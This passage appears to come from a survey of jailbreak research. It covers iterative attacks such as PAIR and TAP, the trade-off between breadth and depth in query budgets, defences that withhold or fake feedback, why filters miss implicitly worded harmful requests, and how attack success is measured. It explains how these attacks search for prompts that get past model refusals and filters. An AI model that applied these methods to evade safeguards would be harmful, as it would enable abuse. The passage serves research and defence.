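Sabbaghi and colleagues explain that PAIR gets only a binary signal, which shows that a prompt failed but not whether it came closer to succeeding than the one before. To check that their own search used its scores, they reversed the ranking of the failed prompts, so that the search treated the worst as the best. The success rate fell, so the gains had not come only from making more attempts. With the correct ranking, their search's average score improved until about round ten and then levelled off.

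Their other explanation is that PAIR's attacker model tends to drift away from the original request after a few refusals. Each refusal pushes it toward prompts the target will accept, and the easiest way to produce one is to ask for something harmless. The target then answers, the judge correctly reports a failure, and the search has become better at avoiding refusals without getting any closer to the harmful content. The evidence for drift is a couple of example transcripts, so this experiment doesn't show how often it happens.

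The comparison has other limits. With only 50 requests, a few different outcomes would change the percentages a lot. The two searches also differed in more than their feedback. The scored search kept a pool of earlier candidates it could return to, and for each request it made 240 queries plus 1,920 further score calculations. Most commercial systems don't provide the probabilities the scored search needs, so for those the researchers used scores from open models. With scores averaged over three open models, it did better than PAIR on GPT-4o, o1-preview, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where it broke 36% of requests against PAIR's 20%. With scores from a single open model, it did worse than PAIR on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Against Cygnet, a model with a strict safety filter, it never broke more than one request in 50.

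Early successes also don't show how much an attack learned from the replies. If half of the requests had a 50% chance of breaking in each round and the other half never broke, plain repetition would get about 12.5% of its successes after round three, close to PAIR's 11%. As in Best-of-N, the easy requests break first. PAIR's record is consistent with learning almost nothing from the replies, but it could also have learned something while the remaining requests got harder.

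To separate the effect of reading the replies from the effect of making more attempts, researchers need to compare revised attempts with an equal number made without reading the replies. Bayoumi and colleagues came close to this comparison in an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, where reading the replies added little.

### Newer models

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked three recent Anthropic models with a set of 7,826 harmful requests, counting a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. PAIR, run for up to 12 rounds, succeeded on 7.7% of the requests tried against Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.7% of those tried against Fable 5, though neither run covered the whole set. The successes against Opus 4.8 were concentrated in the first two rounds.

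He also ran a tree search, which follows several revisions of a prompt at once, for up to three rounds. About half of its successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came in the first round, before there were any replies to use in refining the prompt.

Franco concludes that extra rounds help an attacker little. But the selection of easy requests could produce the same pattern, so a comparison with an attack that gets no feedback is more useful. He also ran such an attack on the full set. It rewords each request once, using persuasion techniques.

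| Target | One rewording, no feedback | Tree search with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| Fable 5 | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| Fable 5.1 | 7.6% | 8.8% |

The tree search made more attempts per request, so part of its advantage comes from breadth. It had a large advantage on Fable 5 but hardly any on Fable 5.1. The value of searching evidently depends heavily on the target, even between two versions of the same model. However, Franco used a different attacker model against Fable 5.1, which makes the Fable 5.1 figures less comparable with the other two. He also did not reproduce a production system's filters and monitoring, which would lower all of these rates.

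In multi-turn attacks, refinement seems to help moderately. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave five published attacks the same limits on turns, retries and queries. Some of them lost much of their advantage, so their published success rates had partly measured how much searching their designers allowed. When the team swapped parts of the attacks one at a time, the method of generating prompts accounted for most of the variation in success, and revising failed prompts brought smaller gains. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes accounting for search effort in the metric itself, by giving a success less weight the more rounds it took.

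One result doesn't fit the pattern of early success. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* reports that, of the PAIR attacks that eventually got past an input filter, only 36% had done so by round three, but 80% had by round four and all had by round five. The last figure has to be 100% because the count excludes attacks that never succeeded. The paper gives no specific reason for the jump at round four. Most of the evidence for early success comes from models tested without a separate filter, and later rounds may matter more when there is one.

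### Withholding feedback

The same paper argues that ordinary refusals help attackers, because each one reliably shows that a prompt failed and so guides the next revision. Its figures are consistent with this claim but don't establish it, because the study had no comparison group of attackers who received something other than a refusal.

A defender can reveal less. Hiding the probabilities appears worthwhile, given the roughly tenfold difference that Kaneko and Baldwin found. Cutting replies down to a bare refusal removes more information, but an attacker can still make many separate attempts, and a search can get some guidance even from which inputs a filter blocks.

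In Franco's two full-scale attacks, Fable 5 returned an empty reply to 44% of attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a non-empty reply, the tree search succeeded about equally often on both models, at 9.7% and 10.1%. Franco infers that Fable 5's advantage against this search came largely from declining to answer. An empty reply both blocks the content and gives the search no feedback, and his data can't show how much each effect contributed.

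A defence can instead make the feedback misleading. ProAct, from *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak*, replaces refusals with fake successes so that the attacker's judge ends the search. On 100 HarmBench requests to the open model Qwen2.5-32B, it cut PAIR's success rate from 46% to 4%. Against X-Teaming, a stronger multi-turn attack, the rate fell only from 99% to 64%.

In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rephrase the target's replies so that they look more harmful to an automated judge. A separate check rejects any rewording that changes the meaning, so the attacker receives the same information but a distorted score. All seven attacks they tried on GPT-4o, five of them multi-turn, succeeded less often.

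Some of that fall could come from attacks stopping early because the judge wrongly reported a complete success. But rewording only the first reply of a conversation substantially reduced X-Teaming's success. Gong and colleagues say this happened because the later prompts built on a harmless reply that the judge had overrated. This result and the reversed rankings in the scored search are the best evidence that feedback matters to the attacks that rely on it.

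Misleading replies also reach people who aren't attacking anything. D-Judge rewords the replies to everyone, with what its designers describe as a small loss in general capability. ProAct acts only when the model refuses, and it caused no loss on a standard test of following instructions. But that test consists of ordinary tasks that a model has little reason to refuse, so it measures almost nothing about over-refusal. If the model wrongly refused a harmless question, ProAct would give the person a fake answer, while an ordinary system would at least tell them that it wouldn't help.

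## Combining breadth and depth

An attacker who can send 100 queries must decide how to divide them between new attempts and revisions of old ones. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes this choice in PAIR as maximizing the chance of a jailbreak while keeping the product of streams and rounds fixed.

Suppose the attacker runs m separate lines of revision with d rounds each. Let pₖ again be the conditional chance of success in round k, and assume it is the same for every line. The probability of at least one success is

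1 − [(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_d)]^m.

When each query's chance of success is small, the overall chance depends almost entirely on the sum of these chances over all m × d queries. For a fixed budget, the best line length is therefore the one with the highest average chance per query. Suppose the chance is 1%, 2% and 4% in the first three rounds and 1% in each later round. With twelve queries, twelve lines of one round have an 11% chance of success, one line of twelve rounds has 15%, and four lines of three rounds have 25%. PAIR's short streams follow the same logic.

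This calculation assumes the attacker fixes the division in advance. In a tree search, the attacker instead adjusts it along the way, dropping lines that look weak and giving their share of the budget to the others.

### The shape of a tree search

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, introduced the best-known example, TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning). Like PAIR, it uses one language model to write prompts and another to evaluate them. Each round has four steps:

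1. The attacker model writes several revisions of each surviving prompt.
2. The evaluator discards revisions that no longer ask for the original harmful content.
3. The program sends the remaining prompts to the target, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. A score of 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search.
4. If there is no jailbreak, the program keeps the highest-scoring prompts for the next round.

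Three numbers set the size of the tree. The branching factor is the number of revisions the attacker model writes for each surviving prompt. The width is the maximum number of prompts that survive a round, and the depth is the maximum number of rounds. TAP prunes, or discards, candidates twice in each round. It removes off-topic prompts before querying the target model and low-scoring ones after the target replies. PAIR is the special case with a branching factor of 1 and no pruning.

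*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes TAP as a beam search, a general method that keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions at each step.

Width differs from breadth because surviving prompts can share ancestors. In a tree with a branching factor of 4, ten surviving prompts could all descend from a single first-round prompt by the end of round three. The Best-of-N formula doesn't apply to them because they are not ten separate attempts.

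Unlike separate attempts, a tree search also assumes that a failed prompt with a high score is more likely than the others to lead to a successful one. If the scores were meaningless, pruning by score would only make the surviving prompts more alike. The reversed-ranking test showed that the scores in Sabbaghi and colleagues' search were informative, but those scores came from word probabilities. TAP instead uses a language model to rate each reply, so if the target answers every prompt with the same flat refusal, the prompts tie and TAP chooses among them arbitrarily.

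### Counting the queries

Mehrotra and colleagues used a branching factor of 4, a width of 10 and a depth of 10. The first round can send 4 queries and the second 4 × 4 = 16. Ten of those 16 prompts survive, so each of the eight remaining rounds can send 10 × 4 = 40. If the evaluator never discards a prompt as off-topic and no prompt succeeds, the total is

4 + 16 + 8 × 40 = 340.

The paper gives a looser limit of 400, which is width × branching × depth. Its more exact formula, as printed, has eleven terms for ten rounds and comes to 380.

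TAP sent an average of only 22.5 queries per request against GPT-4 Turbo, partly because it stops at the first success. An early success takes few queries, since the first two rounds can use at most 20 in total and the first three at most 60.

Off-topic pruning accounts for the rest of the gap. Its effect compounds because a discarded prompt produces no further revisions. If the evaluator discarded two of every four revisions, the attack would send 2, 4, 8 and 16 queries in the first four rounds and 20 in each of the last six, for a total of 150. If the evaluator discarded three of every four, the attack would send one query per round, for a total of 10.

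Another result in the paper isolates the effect of pruning. Against Llama-2-7B with LlamaGuard added, TAP failed on all 50 requests, so stopping at the first success can't have saved any queries. TAP still averaged only 60.3 queries per request, out of a possible 340.

These figures include only queries to the target. Every discarded prompt still requires a call to the attacker model and another to the evaluator. Mehrotra and colleagues put the full cost at under $3 per request for the commercial models they attacked.

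### What each part contributed

Mehrotra and colleagues tested which parts of TAP mattered by removing them one at a time and attacking GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, with the same 50 requests. The table also includes their result for PAIR, which has neither branching nor pruning. GPT-4 Turbo is long obsolete, so the success rates are only of historical interest.

| Version | Branching | Off-topic pruning | Success | Mean queries |
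|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Yes | Yes | 84% | 22.5 |
| TAP without pruning | Yes | No | 72% | 55.4 |
| TAP without branching | No | Yes | 48% | 33.1 |
| PAIR | No | No | 44% | 47.1 |

Pruning clearly saved queries, since the search needed more than twice as many without it. It may also have raised the success rate, which was 84% with pruning and 72% without. But that difference is only six requests, and treating the two runs as independent samples gives it a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 28 percentage points, so it could be chance. The researchers attribute the improvement to removing off-topic prompts, which can otherwise fill all ten places at the end of a round and push out the prompts that still ask for the harmful content. This is the drift that Sabbaghi and colleagues described in PAIR.

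TAP succeeded on 18 more requests with branching than without, a difference too large to put down to chance, but the cause is harder to determine. Without branching, each line has only one prompt at a time, so a single off-topic verdict ends it. To compensate, the researchers repeated this version 40 times per request and counted a success if any repeat worked. Yet it averaged only 33.1 queries. If that average covers all 50 requests, the 26 on which the attack failed received at most 64 queries each over 40 repeats, or fewer than two per repeat.

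Most of those lines must therefore have ended almost immediately, although the settings allowed ten rounds, so the experiment compared a tree with many very short lines. It shows that branching keeps one bad revision from ruining a search, but a comparison with full-length lines might have had a different result.

The ablation also doesn't test the most distinctive part of a tree search, which is ranking prompts by score. All three versions of TAP kept this step, so the results can't show whether keeping the ten highest-scoring prompts works better than keeping ten at random.

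The judge is also a problem, because GPT-4 both steered the search and decided whether it had succeeded. In the researchers' check, it had a false positive rate of 13% and missed no real jailbreaks. A search that stops at the first top score has many chances to trigger a false positive. When people graded the replies, TAP's lead over PAIR on GPT-4 Turbo was 18 percentage points, compared with 40 by GPT-4's count. Franco's more recent tests, in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, had a similar problem. His panel of five judges confirmed only 60% of the successes that TAP's scorer had flagged on Fable 5, and 54% on Opus 4.8.

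Tests on a single target are also weak evidence for general claims about what each part of an attack contributes. The complete TAP succeeded on 94% of requests against GPT-4o, with an average of 16 queries, on 60% against Claude 3 Opus, with an average of 116, and on 4% against Llama-2-7B. Branching and pruning may well have contributed differently on each model. The comparison with PAIR also changed when LlamaGuard checked the replies. On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP still succeeded on 80% of requests, compared with 22% for PAIR, but on Claude 3 Opus PAIR did slightly better, at 48% to TAP's 44%.

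### Comparisons at equal budgets

TAP could send up to 340 queries, while PAIR's limit in these tests was apparently 60, since it averaged exactly 60.0 on Llama-2-7B, where it never succeeded. Average query counts can hide this difference. The higher limit mattered little on the easier targets because TAP usually finished early, but on Claude 3 Opus TAP used about twice as many queries as PAIR. Its higher success rate there may partly reflect its higher limit.

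*Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two attacks on 100 requests from AdvBench, at ten queries per request. TAP succeeded more often than PAIR on all eight models. The gap was only three percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B (69% against 66%) but forty on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (62% against 22%). On Claude Haiku 5.5, the hardest target, TAP succeeded on 15% of requests and PAIR on 2%.

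With the original settings and no off-topic pruning, TAP would still be in its second round after ten queries. Its advantage at this budget therefore probably comes more from which early prompts it sends than from long chains of revision.

TAP's advantage over PAIR looks less secure in another test from the same study. Tan and colleagues replaced the attacker model with Vicuna-13B, an older and weaker one, and repeated the attacks on Qwen2.5-7B. TAP fell from 76% to 32% and PAIR from 57% to 37%, which reversed their order. A tree search relies more on its attacker model, which has to write several useful variations of each prompt. That may explain the reversal, but one result on one target isn't enough to establish it.

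The gap between TAP and PAIR also depended on the measure. On the five open models, TAP averaged 0.725 and PAIR 0.716 on StrongREJECT, which scores how useful a reply would be to someone with a harmful aim. The gap was wider in the yes-or-no count on the same requests, with TAP at 73% and PAIR at 59%.

Tree size also varies between studies. Franco gave TAP a branching factor of 3, a width of 4 and a depth of 3, which allows at most 3 + 9 + 12 = 24 queries per request. TAP's success rates on recent Anthropic models therefore reflect a much smaller search than in the original paper, as well as stronger targets and stricter judging. A larger tree might have succeeded on more requests, although many of the successes came early in the search.

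*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that no single setting represents an attack. The study ran PAIR with one stream and varied the instructions and the number of rounds. With up to three rounds, the share of requests broken by at least one version was higher than the share broken by the best single version, by 19 percentage points on Mistral-7B and 18 on Qwen3-0.6B. Different settings broke different requests, so testing only one way of dividing the query budget can understate how many requests an attacker could break with the same method. However, trying every version takes more queries than running one, so the comparison does not hold the budget fixed.

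### Wider searches in 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly made searches wider. *AutoDAN-Reasoning* (Liu and Xiao, 2025) builds on AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that uses only the target's replies and a library of approaches that worked before. AutoDAN-Turbo generates one prompt per round. Liu and Xiao tested one version that tries several candidates per round and continues from the best, and another that uses a beam search. The table gives the success rates on 400 HarmBench requests.

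| Target | Original | Eight candidates per round | Beam of width eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.8% | 79.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 68.9% | 82.0% | 84.5% |
| o4-mini | 21.2% | 26.1% | 33.7% |

Liu and Xiao call the first version "Best-of-N", although its rounds build on each other instead of being separate attempts. Most of its gains came early, and going from four candidates to eight added about one percentage point on each model.

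Both versions beat the original, but they also sent more queries, and the beam search sent several batches for each one the other version sent. The extra queries could explain some or all of the beam search's lead on o4-mini. At a width of two, it did slightly worse on both Llama models than the version with two candidates per round. The study shows that sending more queries leads to more success, but not how best to divide a fixed number of queries, because the totals were never equal.

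Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, tested GCG and two of its descendants, which optimise a string of text over hundreds of steps. They kept the total number of steps fixed but divided them among many short runs instead of one long one, and then tried the finished strings on seven other models. Average success on those models rose from 52.5% to 69.7% for GCG, and by about 17 and 13 percentage points for the other two methods.

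Some of that improvement came from a new rule for choosing between candidates rather than from breadth. GCG reached 57.0% when the researchers used the rule only to decide which runs to continue, and 66.6% when they used it only to pick the final string, so the final choice evidently accounts for a good deal of the gain.

A separate experiment by Xiao and colleagues gives better evidence on the division, because they varied the number of runs while keeping the total number of steps the same. Several runs generally did better than one, but the gains did not rise steadily with the number of runs. The researchers suggest that too many runs leave too few steps for continuing the good ones, the same trade-off as in the twelve-query example.

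The paper also reports cutting the search time by more than half. The total number of steps stayed the same, so dividing them differently doesn't explain the speedup. Parts of the paper are unfinished. In the results for strings optimised on a second model, all the standard deviations are placeholders, according to a note there, so those error bars carry no information.

An attacker in this study needs full access to one model to run the optimisation, and the target receives only the finished strings, so the fixed total was not a query budget. The result supports breadth in offline optimisation. It is less relevant to a search that has to learn from a commercial system's replies, where each step uses a query.

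### Two meanings of depth

*Breadth Beats Depth* and *Depth, Not Breadth*, which appeared two months earlier, use "breadth" and "depth" differently, so their titles don't necessarily contradict each other. Xiao and colleagues compare many short runs with one long run, which is close to how this section uses the words. For Zhang and colleagues, breadth means varying the surface of a request, such as its spelling and capitalisation, and depth means re-expressing it in a form that looks very different.

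Zhang and colleagues compare two attacks, neither of which revises its prompts in response to the target's replies, so both count here as pure breadth with a depth of one. Their findings and those of Xiao and colleagues can both be true, because the first study compares what a search varies between attempts and the second compares how long each run lasts before another begins.

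## Implicit patterns: when the wording does not state the harm

Here, an implicit pattern is an input whose harmful meaning the reader has to infer because the wording does not state it. Two requests can seek the same harmful help even if only one states the harm. This matters for input filters because they have to classify requests by their text.

The term has no settled meaning in the literature, and similar terms refer to different problems. *Latent Hatred* (2021) defines implicit hate speech by its coded or indirect language, such as sarcasm and metaphor. *Latent Jailbreak* (2023) defines an "implicit malicious instruction" by its purpose of bypassing usage policies, so the wording need not be indirect. The "implicit domain risks" in *MENTOR* (2025) are closer to the meaning used here, but they include requests from people who don't realise that what they want is unsafe.

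In *Beyond Jailbreaks*, Zhou, Yang and Wang (2025) use "implicit harm" for a different problem, harmless-looking questions that become dangerous if the model answers them wrongly, such as whether a person can fly by holding an umbrella. They wrote 413 of these questions, and three leading models of the time answered about 95% correctly when asked plainly. The questions passed an input filter more easily than jailbreak prompts did, but a filter should let them through, because the person asking wants the truth and the danger comes from a false answer.

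### Neighbouring kinds of input

Some attacks use conspicuous wording, such as open instructions to ignore the rules. A filter can catch this wording without working out what the attacker wants, because ordinary users rarely write that way.

Scrambled text states the harm but hides it in a cipher, reversed text or program code. The filter has to decode the text or treat the scrambling itself as suspicious, and filters differ widely in how well they do this. When Xin and colleagues tested an attack of this kind on GPT-4o, OpenAI's moderation service flagged 10% of the prompts, while o3, an OpenAI reasoning model used as a filter, flagged 97%.

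Some requests are harmless in themselves and cause harm only when someone combines them or when an AI agent carries them out badly. *AgentHazard* (2026) splits harmful computer tasks into steps that look innocent individually. No filter in its tests flagged more than 5% of the first steps, and even when given all the steps together, the best filter flagged only 27% of the tasks. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) covers instructions that a reasonable user could give an agent without foreseeing the damage.

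With an implicit pattern, a careful reader can find the harmful meaning in the text alone. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) tested such patterns with instructions for a simulated kitchen robot. Each task, such as turning on a stove, stayed the same while the stated reason for it varied. When the reason only implied harm, human annotators recognised the intent in 82% of the instructions, but none of the three main filters flagged more than 6%.

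The human annotators also labelled 10% of the harmless control instructions as harmful, while the filters flagged none. Karne and Balaji found that most of the filters had to flag about 10% of harmless instructions to stop at least half of the robot runs with implied harm. The gap between people and filters is therefore smaller at equal false-alarm rates than in the headline figures.

### Why filters find implicit patterns hard

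A trained filter learns from examples labelled harmful or harmless, so a feature of the wording helps only if it is more common under one label than the other. For a single phrase, Bayes' rule gives

odds of harm given the phrase = overall odds of harm × P(phrase | harmful) / P(phrase | harmless).

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. If a phrase is 500 times as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones, about one in three requests containing it is harmful. If it is only twice as common, the figure is about one in 500, and blocking the phrase would mostly block harmless requests. A real filter combines many features, but few of them are strong when the harm is implicit.

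Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured the effect of directness using 647 harmful requests, each in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. Language models wrote the new versions and checked that they kept the same intent, and people confirmed this on a sample. Karne set each filter to flag 1% of a pool of harmless prompts. The table shows the share of harmful requests each filter flagged.

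| Filter | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |

The model behind the filters, Gemma-4-31B, had the same weakness. It answered 12 of the requests when they were worded bluntly and 340 when they were worded indirectly. A request counted as answered if at least one of eight replies complied.

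Karne then changed Qwen3Guard's internal activations without changing its input text. Adding the average difference in activations between indirect and blunt requests raised the flag rate from 26% to 100% on the indirect requests that Gemma answered. The same difference calculated from harmless requests raised it to 96%, while a random change of equal size had no effect. Qwen3Guard apparently treats bluntness itself as a sign of harm, although this was one experiment on one filter.

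Retraining Qwen3Guard showed how a filter can learn to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. Karne first trained it on harmful requests at all three levels of directness, alongside ordinary harmless prompts. Its detection rate on new indirect harmful requests that Gemma would answer rose from 24% to 98%. But it also flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording, because all the indirect examples in its training data were labeled harmful. Adding harmless requests at the same three levels cut those false alarms to about 1%, with detection still at 89%.

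Training can just as easily teach the opposite shortcut, which is to treat indirect wording as safe. Karne trained another version on the harmful requests in their original wording and a standard collection of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. Many of those safe prompts are indirect, and detection fell to 4%.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open filter, applies a similar remedy to vocabulary. Its training data uses the same terms in harmful and legitimate requests, since arsonists and fire investigators, for example, both talk about accelerants. The error analysis in *GLiGuard* (2026), which describes another filter, lists indirect phrasing among the reasons that filter missed harmful prompts.

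### Attacks that resemble ordinary requests

In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) compared how often eight known attacks got past a filter. For the filter, they prompted a language model rather than training a classifier. The model scored each request from 0 (definitely harmful) to 4 (definitely harmless), and anything below 2 was blocked. They told the model that users might seek harmful output but didn't describe any particular attack. They tested eleven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, using each as the filter for a second copy of itself. Every attack used the same 100 harmful requests.

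Five of the attacks used openly manipulative, elaborate or scrambled text. Their average pass rates across the 11 filters ranged from 0.2% to 16%. The other three made the request look like an ordinary question or part of an everyday task, and they passed 50%, 53% and 75% of the time. Weakness does not fully explain the conspicuous attacks' low pass rates. One that hid the request in program code produced harmful replies 61% of the time without a filter, but only 2% of its prompts passed the filter.

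Filters differed widely around these averages. Two of the ordinary-looking attacks placed the request in a scenario. GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini let through at most 8% of these prompts, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 let through at least 82%, so a better filter can stop some attacks that look normal. GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini did much worse against the third attack, which reworded the request as an ordinary question. GPT-5 let through 73% of these prompts, o3 86% and o4-mini about half.

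Xu and colleagues report an association between looking normal and passing the filter, but do not claim that one causes the other. They grouped the attacks after seeing the pass rates and reading the filters' explanations, so the pattern needs testing on attacks grouped in advance. Attacks that language models rated as more normal-looking generally passed more often, but nobody checked those ratings against human judgement. A request can also look ordinary and still name the harm, so Karne's experiment, which varied only how directly each request stated its aim, is better evidence about implicit patterns.

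Xu and colleagues also built a new attack that passed more often than any of the eight, although a filter designed to recognise it blocked many of its prompts. They did not measure how many harmless requests that filter would block. They also point out that a filter cannot detect different intentions from identical text. If a worried parent and a fraudster send the same question, a filter that reads only the question has to treat them alike. The model may still be able to help the parent while leaving out the details a fraudster would need.

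### How filters perform against published attacks

Xin and colleagues are more optimistic about filters. They found many of the attacks easy to detect because the prompts were barely disguised. ReNeLLM, which disguises requests more thoroughly, got past some filters more often, but o3 still flagged 97% of ReNeLLM's prompts to GPT-4o.

The study found that at least one filter could detect nearly every technique, but this is a low standard, since a filter that blocks everything would meet it. PromptGuard came close to blocking everything, flagging all the harmless prompts in the test as well as the harmful ones. o3 wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless prompts, and LlamaGuard 6%. These prompts covered the same sensitive topics as the harmful ones, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary use.

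The results are compatible with Karne's. LlamaGuard caught 96% of the harmful prompts that Xin and colleagues sent without any attack, and a later version caught 94% of Karne's blunt requests but only 15% of the indirect ones. Filters can recognise stated harm well and still miss much implied harm.

In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 attacks on nine models using 160 forbidden questions, then added eight defences. Several of the attacks modify handwritten jailbreak prompts, called seeds. The modified prompts resemble each other and are easy to filter. The most successful of these attacks had an average success rate of 87% without the defences and 0% with all eight.

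PAIR and TAP, which need no seeds, held up better. PAIR fell from 64% to 16% and TAP from 65% to 19%. Chu and colleagues attribute this to more natural and varied prompts.

Some of these remaining successes may involve fairly mild requests. Without any attack or added defence, the models answered 42% of the forbidden questions. They answered 3% of those about illegal activities but 94% of those in a category about disclosing the use of AI. The averages under all eight defences don't show which categories the remaining successes came from.

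The two studies also got very different results for PromptGuard. Xin and colleagues found that it flagged about 99% of PAIR's prompts. In Chu and colleagues' test, adding it reduced PAIR's success rate only from 64% to 56%. PromptGuard has separate labels for injected instructions and jailbreaks, so the teams may have counted different labels as a detection. Either way, readers need to know a filter's settings as well as its name to judge its performance.

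### How searching favours normal-looking inputs

An attacker can end up with normal-looking prompts without trying to. Suppose 10% of a search's first prompts look normal, and the filter passes half of those but only 2% of the rest. Normal-looking prompts then make up about 74% of those that pass. If the attacker bases the next round on the prompts that passed, and the new prompts keep their style, about 99% of those that pass in that round will look normal.

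This compounding requires depth, so it doesn't happen in a Best-of-N search.

Selection can only choose among the prompts the search produces. GCG also uses feedback, but its strings of characters look unlike anything a person would write. In Chu and colleagues' test, its success rate fell from 57% to 2% under all eight defences. A filter that measures how improbable a text is brought it down to 9% on its own. PAIR's resilience therefore can't be due to feedback alone, and probably comes in good part from having a language model write its prompts.

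The model's own refusals may also push a search toward prompts that filters miss. Among Karne's indirect requests, the four text filters caught the ones Gemma refused more often than the ones it answered, by factors of 1.1 to 6.4. A search that keeps whatever the model answers would therefore tend to collect such prompts, even if it had never encountered a filter. This is an inference, because Karne's experiment involved no search.

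Adding more filters of the same kind did little to help. Karne tested the four text filters together with three monitors that read the model's internal activations. In 15 of the 21 pairs, both members missed the same requests more often than chance would predict. Karne also tested combining each pair so that it flagged a request if either member did. When each combined pair could flag only 1% of harmless prompts, none did better than the best single filter.

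### Does the harmful content survive?

A high pass rate alone is poor evidence of a successful attack, because a filter also passes prompts that really are harmless. A search may therefore learn to pass the filter by dropping the harmful request, as PAIR's attacker model sometimes did when it drifted off topic. In Xu and colleagues' results, one scenario attack passed the filter 53% of the time on average but got a harmful reply past it only 9% of the time. On GPT-4o, 99 of the attack's 100 prompts passed and none produced a harmful reply.

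However, implicit wording often keeps the harmful content. In Karne's experiment, Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered a softer version of each. Two automated graders compared the answers with the original requests, and for 297 requests (86%) both found at least one answer harmful. The best text filter missed 153 of the 344 requests. At least 106 of those 153 had an answer that both graders found harmful, because only 47 of the 344 did not.

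The reworded questions in Xu and colleagues' study show a similar pattern. With o4-mini, 49% of them passed the filter, 62% produced a harmful reply when there was no filter, and 33% did both. If passing and producing harm were unrelated, the overlap would be about 30%, and it would be lower if the prompts that passed had tended to lose their harmful content. The judge counted any information that someone could plausibly misuse as harmful, so these figures are weak evidence of how useful the replies were.

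A jailbreak may make the model's answer worse even when the request keeps its meaning. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology, and then jailbroke them. The models' accuracy dropped by up to 92%.

The loss in answer quality is much smaller on newer models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models using harmless biology questions. More capable models lost less, and Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort lost very little under nearly all of the jailbreaks. Performance still tended to drop on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning, but developers can't count on jailbroken answers being bad. Most of these jailbreaks do not get past current production classifiers, so the result concerns the quality of the answers,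 not the chance of obtaining them.

If the harmful content does survive, it has to appear in the reply, where an output filter can check for it. On GPT-4o, OpenAI's moderation service flagged 29% of ReNeLLM's prompts but 57% of the replies. The tests by Karne and by Xu and colleagues filtered only the input, so a system that also checks its output should stop some of the attacks that succeeded in those tests.

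## Measuring success

A published attack success rate depends on which requests the researchers chose, how many attempts they allowed, who judged the replies, how harmful a reply had to be to count as a success, and what the attacker could see. Two studies rarely match on all five. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for patients on a new drug and three-year survival for patients on the old one. Both figures may be accurate, but they can't show which drug is better.

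### The request set

Some test sets include requests that aren't really harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 questions from *JailbreakRadar*, many of which models answered without any attack. The questions are supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, but one asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten questions about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. *JailbreakRadar* had reported success rates above 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which may partly mean that the models answered acceptable questions.

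The mix of topics in a test set affects the measured success rate, even if every request is harmful. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco ran two of his attacks on all three of his target models. Across all topics, these attacks succeeded 5.8% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 8.2% on Fable 5.1. On cybersecurity requests alone, the rates were 9.2% on Opus 4.8 and only 1.2% on Fable 5.1. A test set of mostly cybersecurity requests would therefore reverse the ranking of the two models.

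### The budget

Huang and colleagues reported that their attack, which varies how a model samples its words, succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the 89% comes from picking the most promising of 392 replies to each request, while GCG got one reply. An attack with a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 replies, so these figures don't show that the new attack is better than GCG.

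A fairer baseline is to send the plain request as many times as the attack is allowed to try. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the *JailbreakRadar* questions to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, without any attack, and 83% of the questions succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 attacks in the original study scored 88% on that model with about the same number of attempts, although the two studies used different judges. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends reporting both this repeated baseline and a single-attempt baseline.

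Which of two attacks is stronger can depend on the query budget, even when both get the same one. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared TAP with Best-of-N on Llama-3.1-8B. After five queries per request, TAP had succeeded on 60.5% of requests and Best-of-N on 43.5%. After 100 queries, Best-of-N was ahead by 96.0% to 91.5%. Plotting success rate against budget shows this crossover, which a single figure would hide.

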